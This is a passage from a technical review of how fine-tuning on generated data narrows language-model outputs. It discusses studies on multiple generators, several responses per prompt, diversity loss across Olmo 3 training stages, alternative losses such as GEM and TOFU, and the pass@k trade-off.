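All the LLMs in these experiments learned from human responses, so applying the results to generated data is an inference. A model fine-tuned on an LLM-generated dataset is trained to match the generator's distribution, after any filtering. Suppose people give five effective answers to a prompt and the generator gives two. A model that learns the generator's distribution well will also give about two. Its collision ratio will be 1 against the generator and 2.5 against people. More data from the same generator would bring the model closer to two answers, not five. By the same reasoning, a model that starts out narrower than the generator should become more varied from this training.

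Some models' outputs are less varied than the data they were trained on. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the outputs of three families of pretrained models with their public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the data, had the models continue them by two to four tokens, and computed the conditional Vendi score, which discounts variety due to the openings. When tokens were sampled at the models' own probabilities, OLMo's effective number of continuations was 12% lower than in its training data, and Pythia's and GPT-Neo's were 8% lower. Always choosing the most likely token lowered the number by about a third.

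That experiment concerns pretraining and very short continuations. If the openings came from the middle of documents, the models may also have treated them as beginnings, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a fine-tuned model to reproduce all of its generator's variety.

### One generator or several

A developer can broaden the range of answers a model learns to imitate by using several models to generate the training data. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with the questions from Dolly, an instruction dataset written by a company's employees. In the single-source condition, one Llama 3.1 model answered all 13,500 training questions. In the multi-source condition, the questions were split at random among four different models, one of which was again a Llama. They ran both conditions with small, medium and large generators, and also trained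 on the original human answers.

Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on data from the small generators, and Llama 3.1 70B on data from all three sizes. Each trained model then answered each of about 1,500 test questions once. The table shows three measures of the answers. Perplexity is calculated using the same Llama model before fine-tuning. Lexical diversity is 100 times one minus self-BLEU, computed across 100 answers. Semantic diversity is the mean pairwise distance between answers.

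| Model and training data | Perplexity | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no fine-tuning | 1.30 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 8B, one small generator | 1.26 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| 8B, four small generators | 1.38 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| 8B, human answers | 2.68 | 52.1 | 0.968 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 1.20 | 58.4 | 0.952 |
| 70B, one small generator | 1.27 | 55.1 | 0.956 |
| 70B, four small generators | 1.38 | 56.2 | 0.954 |
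| 70B, one medium generator | 1.15 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 70B, four medium generators | 1.26 | 58.9 | 0.955 |
| 70B, one large generator | 1.17 | 57.2 | 0.954 |
| 70B, four large generators | 1.42 | 61.7 | 0.945 |
| 70B, human answers | 2.41 | 61.5 | 0.970 |

Perplexity was higher with four generators than with one in every comparison. Schaffelder and Gatt take this as evidence that using several sources mitigates the narrowing. But perplexity of this kind combines two quantities. If $q$ is the fine-tuned model and $q_0$ the model before fine-tuning, the average cost of the new outputs under the old model is

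$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\ln q_0(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

Only the first term, the entropy of the fine-tuned model, measures variety. A model that gave the same odd answer to every question would have an entropy of zero and a high perplexity.

By the lexical scores, however, the 8B model's answers were less varied after fine-tuning on any of the datasets. They were least varied after training on human answers, although those raised perplexity the most. The human training answers had a much larger vocabulary than Llama's, with about 64,000 different words per million against 43,000 according to the paper's fitted curves, but this did not lead to greater lexical diversity between the 8B model's answers. Human answers are also much shorter, and learning to write short answers may by itself change a model's scores.

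For the 70B model, using four generators instead of one made the outputs more lexically diverse at every size, by between 1.1 and 4.5 points. This is the study's best evidence that variety across generators carries over to the outputs. However, the scores come from samples of 100 answers, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

Semantic diversity barely changed, and the researchers found no significant differences. They measured it as the mean pairwise distance between answers to 1,500 unrelated questions, a measure that was unlikely to detect any.

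Models trained on answers from four generators also predicted human writing better than models trained on answers from one. On held-out human answers, the 8B model's perplexity was 8.3 before fine-tuning, 11.0 after training on answers from one generator, 6.9 after training on answers from four, and 4.3 after training on human answers. A model can do badly on this test because it is too narrow or because it has the wrong style.

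The single source was always a Llama model, as was the model being trained. The two were the same model when the 8B model was trained on small-generator data and when the 70B model was trained on medium-generator data. The multi-source condition therefore changed both the number of generators and how familiar the text was to the model being trained. Llama 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers and 2.6 on those of the other small models. Llama's answers were also the least varied in wording. Training on Qwen's answers alone might have produced much of the same effect, and without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from having several sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate source diversity from the wider effects of mixing different kinds of text.

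### Several responses to the same prompt

Most prompts in those datasets had one response, and the tests collected one answer per question. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026) more directly studied diversity among responses to the same prompt. The model's task is to write a plausible sentence that uses all of three to five given words, such as "dog", "throw" and "frisbee". CommonGen, an existing human-written training set for this task, has about two sentences per set of words.

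The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B to generate a larger dataset, CommonSyn, with about four sentences per set of words. They made it in four steps:

1. Take two words from an existing set and have the generator add one to three others that could belong in the same scene.
2. Have the generator write sentences in three ways: one at a time, four at once, and one at a time after a short explanation of how the words relate.
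3. Drop sentences that omit a word or that a judge model rates as implausible. For each set of words, keep up to eight sentences that differ most from the rest.
4. Rank all the remaining sentences by a combination of quality and distance from the rest of the pool, and keep the top 83,184.

Fine-tuning on CommonSyn raised Qwen2.5-7B's semantic diversity (the average embedding distance between sentences, times 100) from 16.3 to 33.7. But fine-tuning on the human-written sentences raised it to 31.2, so selecting data for variety accounts for only a small part of the increase. CommonSyn had a clearer advantage in quality. The combined score for plausibility and use of all the given words rose from 39.6 to 45.0 with CommonSyn and fell to 28.8 with the human data.

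Llama-3.1-8B's diversity instead fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.2. Its high starting score came from long sentences that often left words out. Across the paper's six best models, diversity ranged from 13.6 to 35.1 before training and from 30.7 to 34.2 afterwards. Skobelev and colleagues' theory predicts this convergence for models that learn the same target from different starting points, and most of the target text here was generated.

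The clearest evidence that variety carries over comes from training Llama-3.1-8B on different versions of the data. The table shows the diversity and quality of its outputs.

| Training sentences | Output diversity | Output quality |
|---|---|---|
| Generated one at a time | 24.6 | 48.3 |
| Generated four at once | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Generated after an explanation | 32.0 | 41.2 |
| All three kinds together | 31.4 | 47.2 |
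| CommonSyn (the final selection) | 34.2 | 44.7 |
| Generated with personas | 35.6 | 19.6 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 31.1 | 40.4 |
| Written by people | 30.7 | 27.2 |

The first two rows use the same generator and the same kind of prompt. When the generator wrote one sentence at a time, it tended to repeat itself, and the trained model's outputs varied little. When it wrote four at once, the trained model's outputs were almost 50% more varied by this measure, though a smaller share of them were good. Prismatic Synthesis, which selects training examples by their gradients and worked well for maths, gave less varied outputs than asking for four sentences, so a method that finds useful variety for training doesn't necessarily produce the most varied outputs.

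Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on CommonSyn made its wording more varied on three other tasks (explaining absurd statements, suggesting causes of events and ending short stories), but changed its semantic diversity by at most 1.5 points. Llama's semantic diversity hadn't increased on the original task either, so a model that had gained more, such as Qwen2.5-7B, would have made a better test. Training on the human-written sentences instead raised semantic diversity on all three tasks, but it roughly halved the quality scores, and many of the outputs were nonsensical.

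*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) varied the number of responses per prompt when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on more responses per prompt lowered the loss on unseen reference responses, which means the model fitted the target distribution better. The gain was larger for datasets in which responses to the same prompt varied a lot. The paper also tested paraphrased prompts with the same total number of training pairs. Giving each paraphrase a different response worked as well as giving one prompt several responses, but giving the paraphrases nearly identical responses worked much worse.

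The type of variation also matters. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a training set with several answers per question that differ in wording but share a meaning. The generator sees its earlier answers when it writes each new one, and an automatic check removes any that change the meaning. The data is meant to make a model's answers vary more from sample to sample, but by design it teaches the model to rephrase an answer rather than propose a different one.

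### Variety passed on through unrelated text

Generated data can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) studies how models passively inherit properties of the models that generated their training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, called subliminal learning, in which a model prompted to prefer cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference.

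*On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether diversity carries over when models are fine-tuned on generated number sequences. The researchers checked which nouns the fine-tuned models produced and how they scored on creativity tests. Tendencies in the generator's output distribution partly carried over. Stronger fine-tuning could make the outputs collapse, while lighter training over several generations preserved diversity and slightly increased it. If the effect is reliable, measuring the variety of a dataset's text can miss part of what a model will learn from it.

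However, number sequences can transmit much of a trait simply through how often each number appears, which a developer could in principle measure. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the numbers in a generator's sequences with random draws from its distribution of first numbers. This removed the order and context of the numbers but kept their frequencies. Training on the new sequences preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer, across four traits and three versions of a model with 160 million parameters. Transfer was also stronger when the generator's first numbers were less varied, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between entropy and transfer across 11 models. These experiments tested traits such as a preference for dogs, so they don't establish how a tendency towards varied writing is passed on.

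### Which training sets keep their variety

Kovač and colleagues also looked for properties of the datasets that explain why some lost more variety than others in their chains of 20 models. They divided tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, with generated text making up an eighth or a quarter of each addition to the data. They then used regression to relate six properties of the original human text to the change in the outputs between the first model and the last.

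Higher-quality text was associated with smaller losses of semantic diversity. Greater semantic diversity in the original text was associated with smaller losses of quality, but across all the data it had no significant relationship with later losses of semantic diversity. The evidence that semantic diversity mitigates these losses, as the paper's summary states, is therefore clearer for quality than for diversity.

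Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor, and it was associated with larger losses in 11 of 18 regressions. One explanation is that text with more varied wording has more to lose. But the paper's main text defines its lexical measure as plain self-BLEU, which rises as texts become more alike. If the researchers didn't reverse the score, the result means that less varied wording was associated with larger losses. Because of this ambiguity, the result doesn't justify reducing the variety of wording in a dataset.

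The absolute scores, which are easier to interpret, show that datasets that were more varied at the start generally still gave more varied outputs after 20 generations, so pooled variety carried over, though some was lost. In a separate experiment on tweets by US senators, neutral tweets gradually replaced strongly partisan ones, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. These models were small and the chains began with human text, so the losses may differ in size after a single round of training on a larger model's outputs.

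### When pooled variety is enough

Variety among the training prompts carries over to the outputs as long as users also send varied prompts. One answer per training prompt is then enough, for example when training a model to classify messages or solve problems with one correct solution.

If users will repeat a request and expect something new each time, as with stories or names, the training data needs different responses to the same prompt or to prompts the model treats as similar. One response per prompt is not always a problem. In Schaffelder and Gatt's multi-source data, for example, nothing in a question indicated which of four models had answered it. The best prediction was therefore a mixture of all four styles, and a model that learned this mixture could answer one question in different ways. They didn't sample their models repeatedly on the same question, so this remains untested.

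The same reasoning applies to attributes, such as personas, that developers add to make generated data more varied. Suppose a generator writes jokes for four equally common personas and always tells the same joke for the same persona. If the persona stays in the training prompt, the model can learn which joke goes with it, and the per-prompt entropy is 0 bits. If the developer shortens every prompt to "Write a joke", the same four jokes have a per-prompt entropy of 2 bits, and the model has to use all four to minimize training loss. Users who never mention a persona would benefit only from the second version. Removing an attribute makes sense only if every response still suits the prompt that remains. For example, training on a formal reply to a request for slang would teach the model to ignore instructions.

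With a fixed number of examples, more responses per prompt means fewer prompts. A developer can test this trade-off by having one generator answer 10,000 prompts once each, and a random 2,500 of them four times each. After fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each dataset, the developer compares the per-prompt diversity and quality of the two models' responses to new prompts. If the model trained on four responses per prompt gives more varied and equally good responses, the extra responses helped more than the prompts they replaced.

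## Finding the cause of narrowing and changing the training

When a trained model's outputs have narrowed, the remedy depends on the cause. The training responses may be narrow, or the model may have overfitted to too few of them. Fine-tuning may have made the model forget answers it knew from pretraining. A later stage, such as preference training or reinforcement learning, may also be responsible. Some of the lost diversity may be harmless because it came from mistakes the model no longer makes.

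| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training responses | Sample the generator and the trained model on the same new prompts | Both are about equally narrow |
| Overfitting to few examples | Retrain on more examples from the same generator, or for fewer passes | The model was narrower than the generator, and the gap shrinks |
| Forgetting | Retrain with some general text mixed in, and test on prompts unlike the training set | Variety returns on those prompts |
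| Later training stages | Run the same diversity test after every stage | The drop appears only after a later stage |
| Fewer wrong answers | Compare only the correct answers, on the same problems | Most of the drop disappears |

Several causes can operate at once. The last two tests need no retraining, so a developer can start with them.

### Following one model through its training

Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after every stage, which was possible because its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) each time. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about values. They drew 16 responses per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task. All the checkpoints descend from one base model, by three routes:

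- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two generators, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training followed, in the form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded responses that passed a check.
- **Instruct** had the same three kinds of training. Its SFT set held about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from several sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
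- **RL-Zero** had only reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

The table shows semantic diversity, measured as the average embedding distance between the 16 responses to a prompt. The researchers removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
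|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The sampling temperature doesn't explain losses of this size. The researchers sampled every model at 0.6. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, but lowering it to 0.6 reduced that model's semantic diversity by only 11%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the SFT stage to the data, since two generators give a narrower range of responses than many. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. The figure of −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. This recovery makes sense, since a model that starts out narrower than its target should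 become more varied as it learns that target. But we can't infer from it what the Instruct data would have done to the base model directly.

The two datasets differ in format, tasks and which models wrote them, as well as in how many models did. After SFT, the Instruct model's outputs were more varied than the other model's on 13 of the 15 tasks, but less varied on IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) and WildBench (requests from real users). To isolate the effect of the number of generators, a researcher would have to fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two generators and the other with answers from many.

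Preference training removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. The researchers suggest that once a model has narrowed, the better and worse responses in each pair are both close to what it would already write, so training on the pair changes little. The preference data also differed between the routes, which may account for some of the gap. Results on a single benchmark can differ greatly from these averages. On GSM8K, preference training raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

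Instruct was trained on broader data than Think, but its outputs were no more varied by the end of training. This weakens the paper's advice to use more generators, at least for developers who plan further training after SFT.

RL-Zero's outputs stayed varied partly because training changed the model little. Its six versions answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. However, one version improved from 2% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its programs overall did not become less diverse, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

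Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the answers that follow. They made the Think models answer directly by filling in an empty reasoning section, and they report that this recovered no diversity on any task. However, their figures show that it did for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. The summaries got much worse, so some of the added diversity may come from the drop in quality. On the other 12 tasks, removing the reasoning made little difference or reduced diversity, which supports the paper's view that the narrowing is mostly in the model's weights.

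### Separating lost errors from lost correct answers

After SFT, the Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it got 92% of answers right, and 54% on geometry problems, where it got 50% right. We would expect this pattern if some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers.

To measure that part, Karouzos and colleagues computed diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all 16 responses and for the correct ones alone. For example, if diversity falls by 0.10 among all responses and by 0.06 among correct ones, 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from having fewer errors. The table shows the results of this calculation using the paper's figures for the base model and the final Instruct model.

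| Task | All responses, before and after | Correct responses, before and after | Share of the loss found among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
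| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The shares in the paper's text are somewhat different. The share for MBPP is given as 38%, which is 100% minus 62%, so the two parts may be swapped in the text. For the Think model straight after SFT, the shares on the three maths tasks were between 68% and 74%, so most of the narrowing on maths affected correct answers.

The low share on HumanEval is less reliable. Only 18% of the base model's programs were correct in this analysis, and another table in the paper gives 2%. The calculation needs at least two correct responses per problem, so for the base model it covers only the problems that model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The Instruct model solved many more, including harder ones, so the two averages cover different problems. This affects all six tasks to some degree. A fairer version would use only the problems that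 both models solved at least twice, and compare equal numbers of correct answers.

For code, text embeddings may also miss differences that matter to programmers, so the researchers compared the syntax trees of correct programs. On MBPP, the average distance between trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and did not fall in Instruct.

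### When wording becomes more varied and meaning less

In story writing, where there are no correct answers to separate out, Think's lexical diversity rose while its semantic diversity fell. The adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories in 16 attempts to 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the later models express much the same content in varied words.

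Lexical diversity may have risen more because the base model repeats itself than because Think's writing is varied. Base models often repeat phrases within a long text when sampled at a low temperature, which would explain a score as low as 0.23. Think's lexical diversity was higher than the base model's on ten of the 15 tasks and lower on the other five, which included GSM8K and both programming tests.

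A third measure suggests the stories remained more different than their embeddings imply. The researchers used a classifier to check whether sentences at the same position in two responses agree with or contradict each other. A score of 1 is neutral on average, and a higher score means that contradictions outweigh agreement. For stories, the score was 1.16 in the base model and 1.12 in Think. Two stories with a similar theme and mood can have similar embeddings even though different things happen in them. When the measures differ like this, a developer should read some of the stories before deciding what the model has lost.

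### Why another benchmark found little effect of SFT

Guo, Shang and Clavel had reached a different conclusion about SFT a year earlier. They tested an older OLMo model on story generation before and after SFT, and found almost no change in lexical, syntactic or semantic diversity. Preference training then lowered syntactic diversity and raised lexical diversity. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six model families, and found that the tuned versions had more varied words but less varied sentence structures and meanings.

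Karouzos and colleagues say their result challenges this finding and suggest that the breadth of the SFT data explains the difference. But the two groups also measured different things. Guo, Shang and Clavel measured diversity across a pool of stories, one per prompt. This pooled diversity can stay the same even if a model that used to write many different stories for a prompt now always writes the same one, so both results can be right. Computing both pooled and per-prompt diversity on one set of outputs would show how much of the disagreement is due to the data.

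A third study supports the view that SFT alone can reduce per-prompt diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 LLM-generated examples, with no preference training afterwards. They drew ten responses to each of 129 short requests and computed self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when responses share more phrasing. Self-BLEU rose from 13.9 to 45.0 for OLMo-2-13B and also rose clearly for the other five models. A judge model scored the fine-tuned models' responses higher for coherence and fluency, so the base models' variety probably included some bad text. They didn't fine-tune any models on human-written responses for comparison, so the results don't separate the effect of generated data from the effect of SFT in general.

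### How the usual loss lowers the probability of alternatives

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two processes. One is forgetting, in which the model loses responses it learned in pretraining that are missing from the fine-tuning data. The other is neglect of rare patterns, in which the model fails to learn uncommon kinds of responses that the data does contain. They tested several alternatives to the cross-entropy loss that should counteract one or both processes.

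Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* how cross-entropy can cause forgetting. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. For each training token, cross-entropy raises the logit of the token in the data and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability. If the data has "I like coffee" and the model also considers "tea" likely, training makes "tea" less likely, although nothing is wrong with it.

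Their alternative is called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization. The original derivation describes a game between the model and a second distribution that controls which tokens lose probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradients as a simpler loss, cross-entropy computed on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = -\beta \log p^{(\beta)}(y)$$

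Here $y$ is the token in the data, $p$ is the model's distribution, and $p^{(\beta)}$ is the same distribution sharpened by a temperature $\beta$ between 0 and 1. During training, $p^{(\beta)}$ gives $y$ a high probability before $p$ does, so the training updates shrink sooner.

If training succeeds completely, the sharpened copy matches the data, so the model itself is more varied than the data. Suppose the data continues a sentence with "coffee" 80% of the time and "tea" 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.8$, the fully trained model would give them 75% and 25%. A model trained with ordinary cross-entropy would give the same proportions at a sampling temperature of $1/\beta = 1.25$. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two methods differ in practice because fine-tuning stops long before this point. However, they don't compare GEM with a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature,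 which would be the obvious way to check.

GEM also lowers the more likely alternatives by a larger share of the total than cross-entropy does. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the training data. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of the others by amounts proportional to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\beta = 0.8$, GEM lowers them by amounts proportional to 0.44, 0.30 and 0.08, so the least likely alternative loses a little less. At $\beta = 1$, GEM is the same as cross-entropy. As $\beta$ approaches 0, only the model's top choice loses probability, and training stops once the right token is the top choice.

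### Giving more weight to rare tokens

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers use it when some classes have few examples. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the right token:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p(y))^{\gamma} \log p(y)$$

With one correct token at each position, this amounts to multiplying the cross-entropy gradient by

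$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where $p$ is short for $p(y)$. Tokens that the model already predicts well then have almost no influence, and training concentrates on those it finds hard, which should include rare patterns.

Klypa and Cherednichenko combine the two ideas in a loss called TOFU (Tempered Focal), which multiplies the GEM gradient by $g(p,\gamma)$. They compute this weight from the model's original probabilities rather than the sharpened ones, because sharpening makes unlikely tokens even less likely, which would give the hardest tokens too much weight. They also treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

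The table shows how strongly each loss raises the logit of the right token when the model chooses between two tokens. It uses $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 3$, the settings chosen for TOFU.

| Current probability of the right token | Cross-entropy | GEM | Focal loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

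Once the right token has a probability of 0.9, focal loss and TOFU hardly change the model, while cross-entropy keeps lowering the alternative's probability.

### What the new losses achieve

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared these losses on the short requests and on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that have many good answers. For each prompt, Distinct is the number of responses out of ten that differ in meaning, and Utility is a model's rating of how useful the responses are. Both scores range from 1 to 10. They also tested λ-PR, an earlier loss that ignores any token whose probability is already above a threshold and gives less weight to very unlikely tokens. The table averages the results for the six models after training on Alpaca.

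| Loss | Self-BLEU, short requests (lower is more varied) | Quality, short requests (0–5) | Distinct, NoveltyBench | Utility, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Focal loss | 27.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

λ-PR has the highest Distinct score and almost the lowest possible Utility. Ten incoherent responses differ from one another, so a developer who looked only at Distinct would choose the worst model in the table.

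GEM, focal loss and TOFU all raised diversity with little drop in quality. TOFU reduced shared phrasing more than GEM, but it led by only 0.2 points on NoveltyBench, and GEM had slightly higher Utility. With a second training dataset, UltraFeedback, TOFU led GEM by 0.1 points in Distinct, and both had lower Utility than cross-entropy (2.4 against 2.7). The judge's scores vary a lot between prompts, so these small differences in Utility may mean little.

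In one example from the paper, a Mistral model trained with cross-entropy told only five different jokes when asked for a funny joke ten times, and four of its answers were about a chicken at a séance. The TOFU-trained version told many more different jokes, but some made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

The drawback is clearer in maths. One Qwen model's average accuracy on GSM8K was 46.8% with TOFU, compared with 60.1% with cross-entropy, although the TOFU model more often solved a problem in at least one of 16 attempts. The researchers sampled the cross-entropy model at a temperature of 1 and the TOFU model at 0.3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

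TOFU did not clearly reduce scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests. But the models always chose the most likely token on these tests, so the scores can't reveal factual errors that appear only when a model samples less likely tokens.

### Whether the results identify the cause

Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of GEM as evidence of forgetting and the success of focal loss as evidence that models neglect rare patterns. The inference is weak because both losses also weaken the training signal once the correct token is likely. This alone leaves more probability for alternatives, so either loss could make outputs more varied whichever process had narrowed them. A direct test of neglect would add a known number of unusual responses to the training set and count how often the trained model produces responses of that kind.

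Li and colleagues have better evidence on forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with each loss and tested it on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Average scores fell by 1.5 points with cross-entropy and by 0.3 with GEM, which also kept the weights closer to those of the pretrained model. Raising the temperature after ordinary training wouldn't reduce forgetting, because it doesn't change how the model ranks answers. A lower learning rate might, since it would also keep the weights closer to the pretrained ones.

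In the same experiment, the entropy of the model's distribution was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Weight decay and random noise in the embeddings, two common measures against overfitting, gave 0.41 and 0.43. This suggests that ordinary remedies for overfitting are not enough, though it doesn't rule out overfitting as a cause. GEM and cross-entropy scored almost the same on single answers, in both chat and code.

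### Changing the loss or changing the data

Changing the loss needs no new data, and GEM takes about as much memory and time as cross-entropy. Changing the loss is most promising when the model is narrower than its generator, or when the pretrained model gave good answers that the dataset lacks. It can't add ideas that are in neither the pretrained model nor the dataset. The new loss also applies to every token, including those that shouldn't vary, such as the digits of a sum.

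Changing the data gives a developer more control, because they can include several responses only for prompts that have several good answers. It can also introduce new answers from other generators or from people. The effect can be large, as in the CommonSyn experiments, though it may reduce quality somewhat. But more varied data may not stop an overfitting model from becoming narrower than its target.

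Klypa and Cherednichenko tried every loss on two datasets but did not vary the diversity of either, so their results don't show whether changing the data or changing the loss works better, or whether the gains add up. A developer can find out with four training runs, using cross-entropy and GEM on both the original dataset and a version with several responses per prompt. Sampling the cross-entropy models at a few higher temperatures as well shows whether GEM does anything that raising the temperature could not. The comparison should be at equal quality, since any of these methods can increase variety by making responses worse. If preference training will follow, the developer should repeat the test after it, because that stage can narrow the outputs again.

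## Deciding whether narrower outputs harm the task

Fine-tuning can raise the share of questions a model answers correctly while narrowing the range of answers it gives. Whether the narrower range harms the task depends on how many outputs people sample for each prompt and how they choose among them.

### One attempt or sixteen

For reasoning tasks, researchers usually study this trade-off with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

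Suppose Model A always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves every problem with probability 0.3 per attempt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| pass@3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| pass@16 | 0.60 | 0.997 |

Model A is better for someone who will read only one answer, but Model B is better for a programmer who can run sixteen candidate programs against a set of tests, because they will find a correct program for nearly every problem. If users can't recognise the correct answer, pass@16 is only an upper limit on the accuracy they can get from sixteen attempts.

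To estimate pass@k, a tester draws $n$ answers per problem, with $n \ge k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$. The estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 16 answers, 4 of them correct, pass@4 is $1 - 495/1820 = 0.73$. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^4$ gives 0.68, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

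Pass@k does not measure diversity directly. A model that always writes the same correct proof and a model that writes sixteen different correct proofs both score 1. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show this in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and another with SFT on the model's own shortest correct solutions. Pass@32 was 0.97 for both, but distinct-3 among correct solutions was 0.44 after reinforcement learning and 0.51 after SFT.

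### Training longer on reasoning data

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions per test question from checkpoints saved during training. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's solutions to each question also became more similar in their final answers, arithmetic steps and embeddings.

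Pass@8 can fall only modestly when the tester tunes the sampling temperature. For Qwen, it was 0.760 at the best checkpoint and 0.737 at the last. Repeated answers lowered the score by more than that, since the last checkpoint would have scored 0.878 if its eight guesses had been its eight most likely different answers.

Dang and colleagues explain the opposite movements by how success rates vary between problems. If $m$ is the average error rate per attempt and $V$ is the variance of the success rate across problems, then

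$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - (m^2 + V)$$

Model A has $m = 0.4$ and $V = 0.24$, which gives 0.60. Model B has $m = 0.7$ and $V = 0$, which gives 0.51. Long SFT lowers the average error rate but pushes the success rate on each problem towards 0 or 1, as the model settles on one answer per problem. The more attempts the model gets, the more this variance reduces the share of problems it solves at least once.

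Their remedy is to average the weights of the last checkpoint, $w_t$, with those of an early one, $w_0$:

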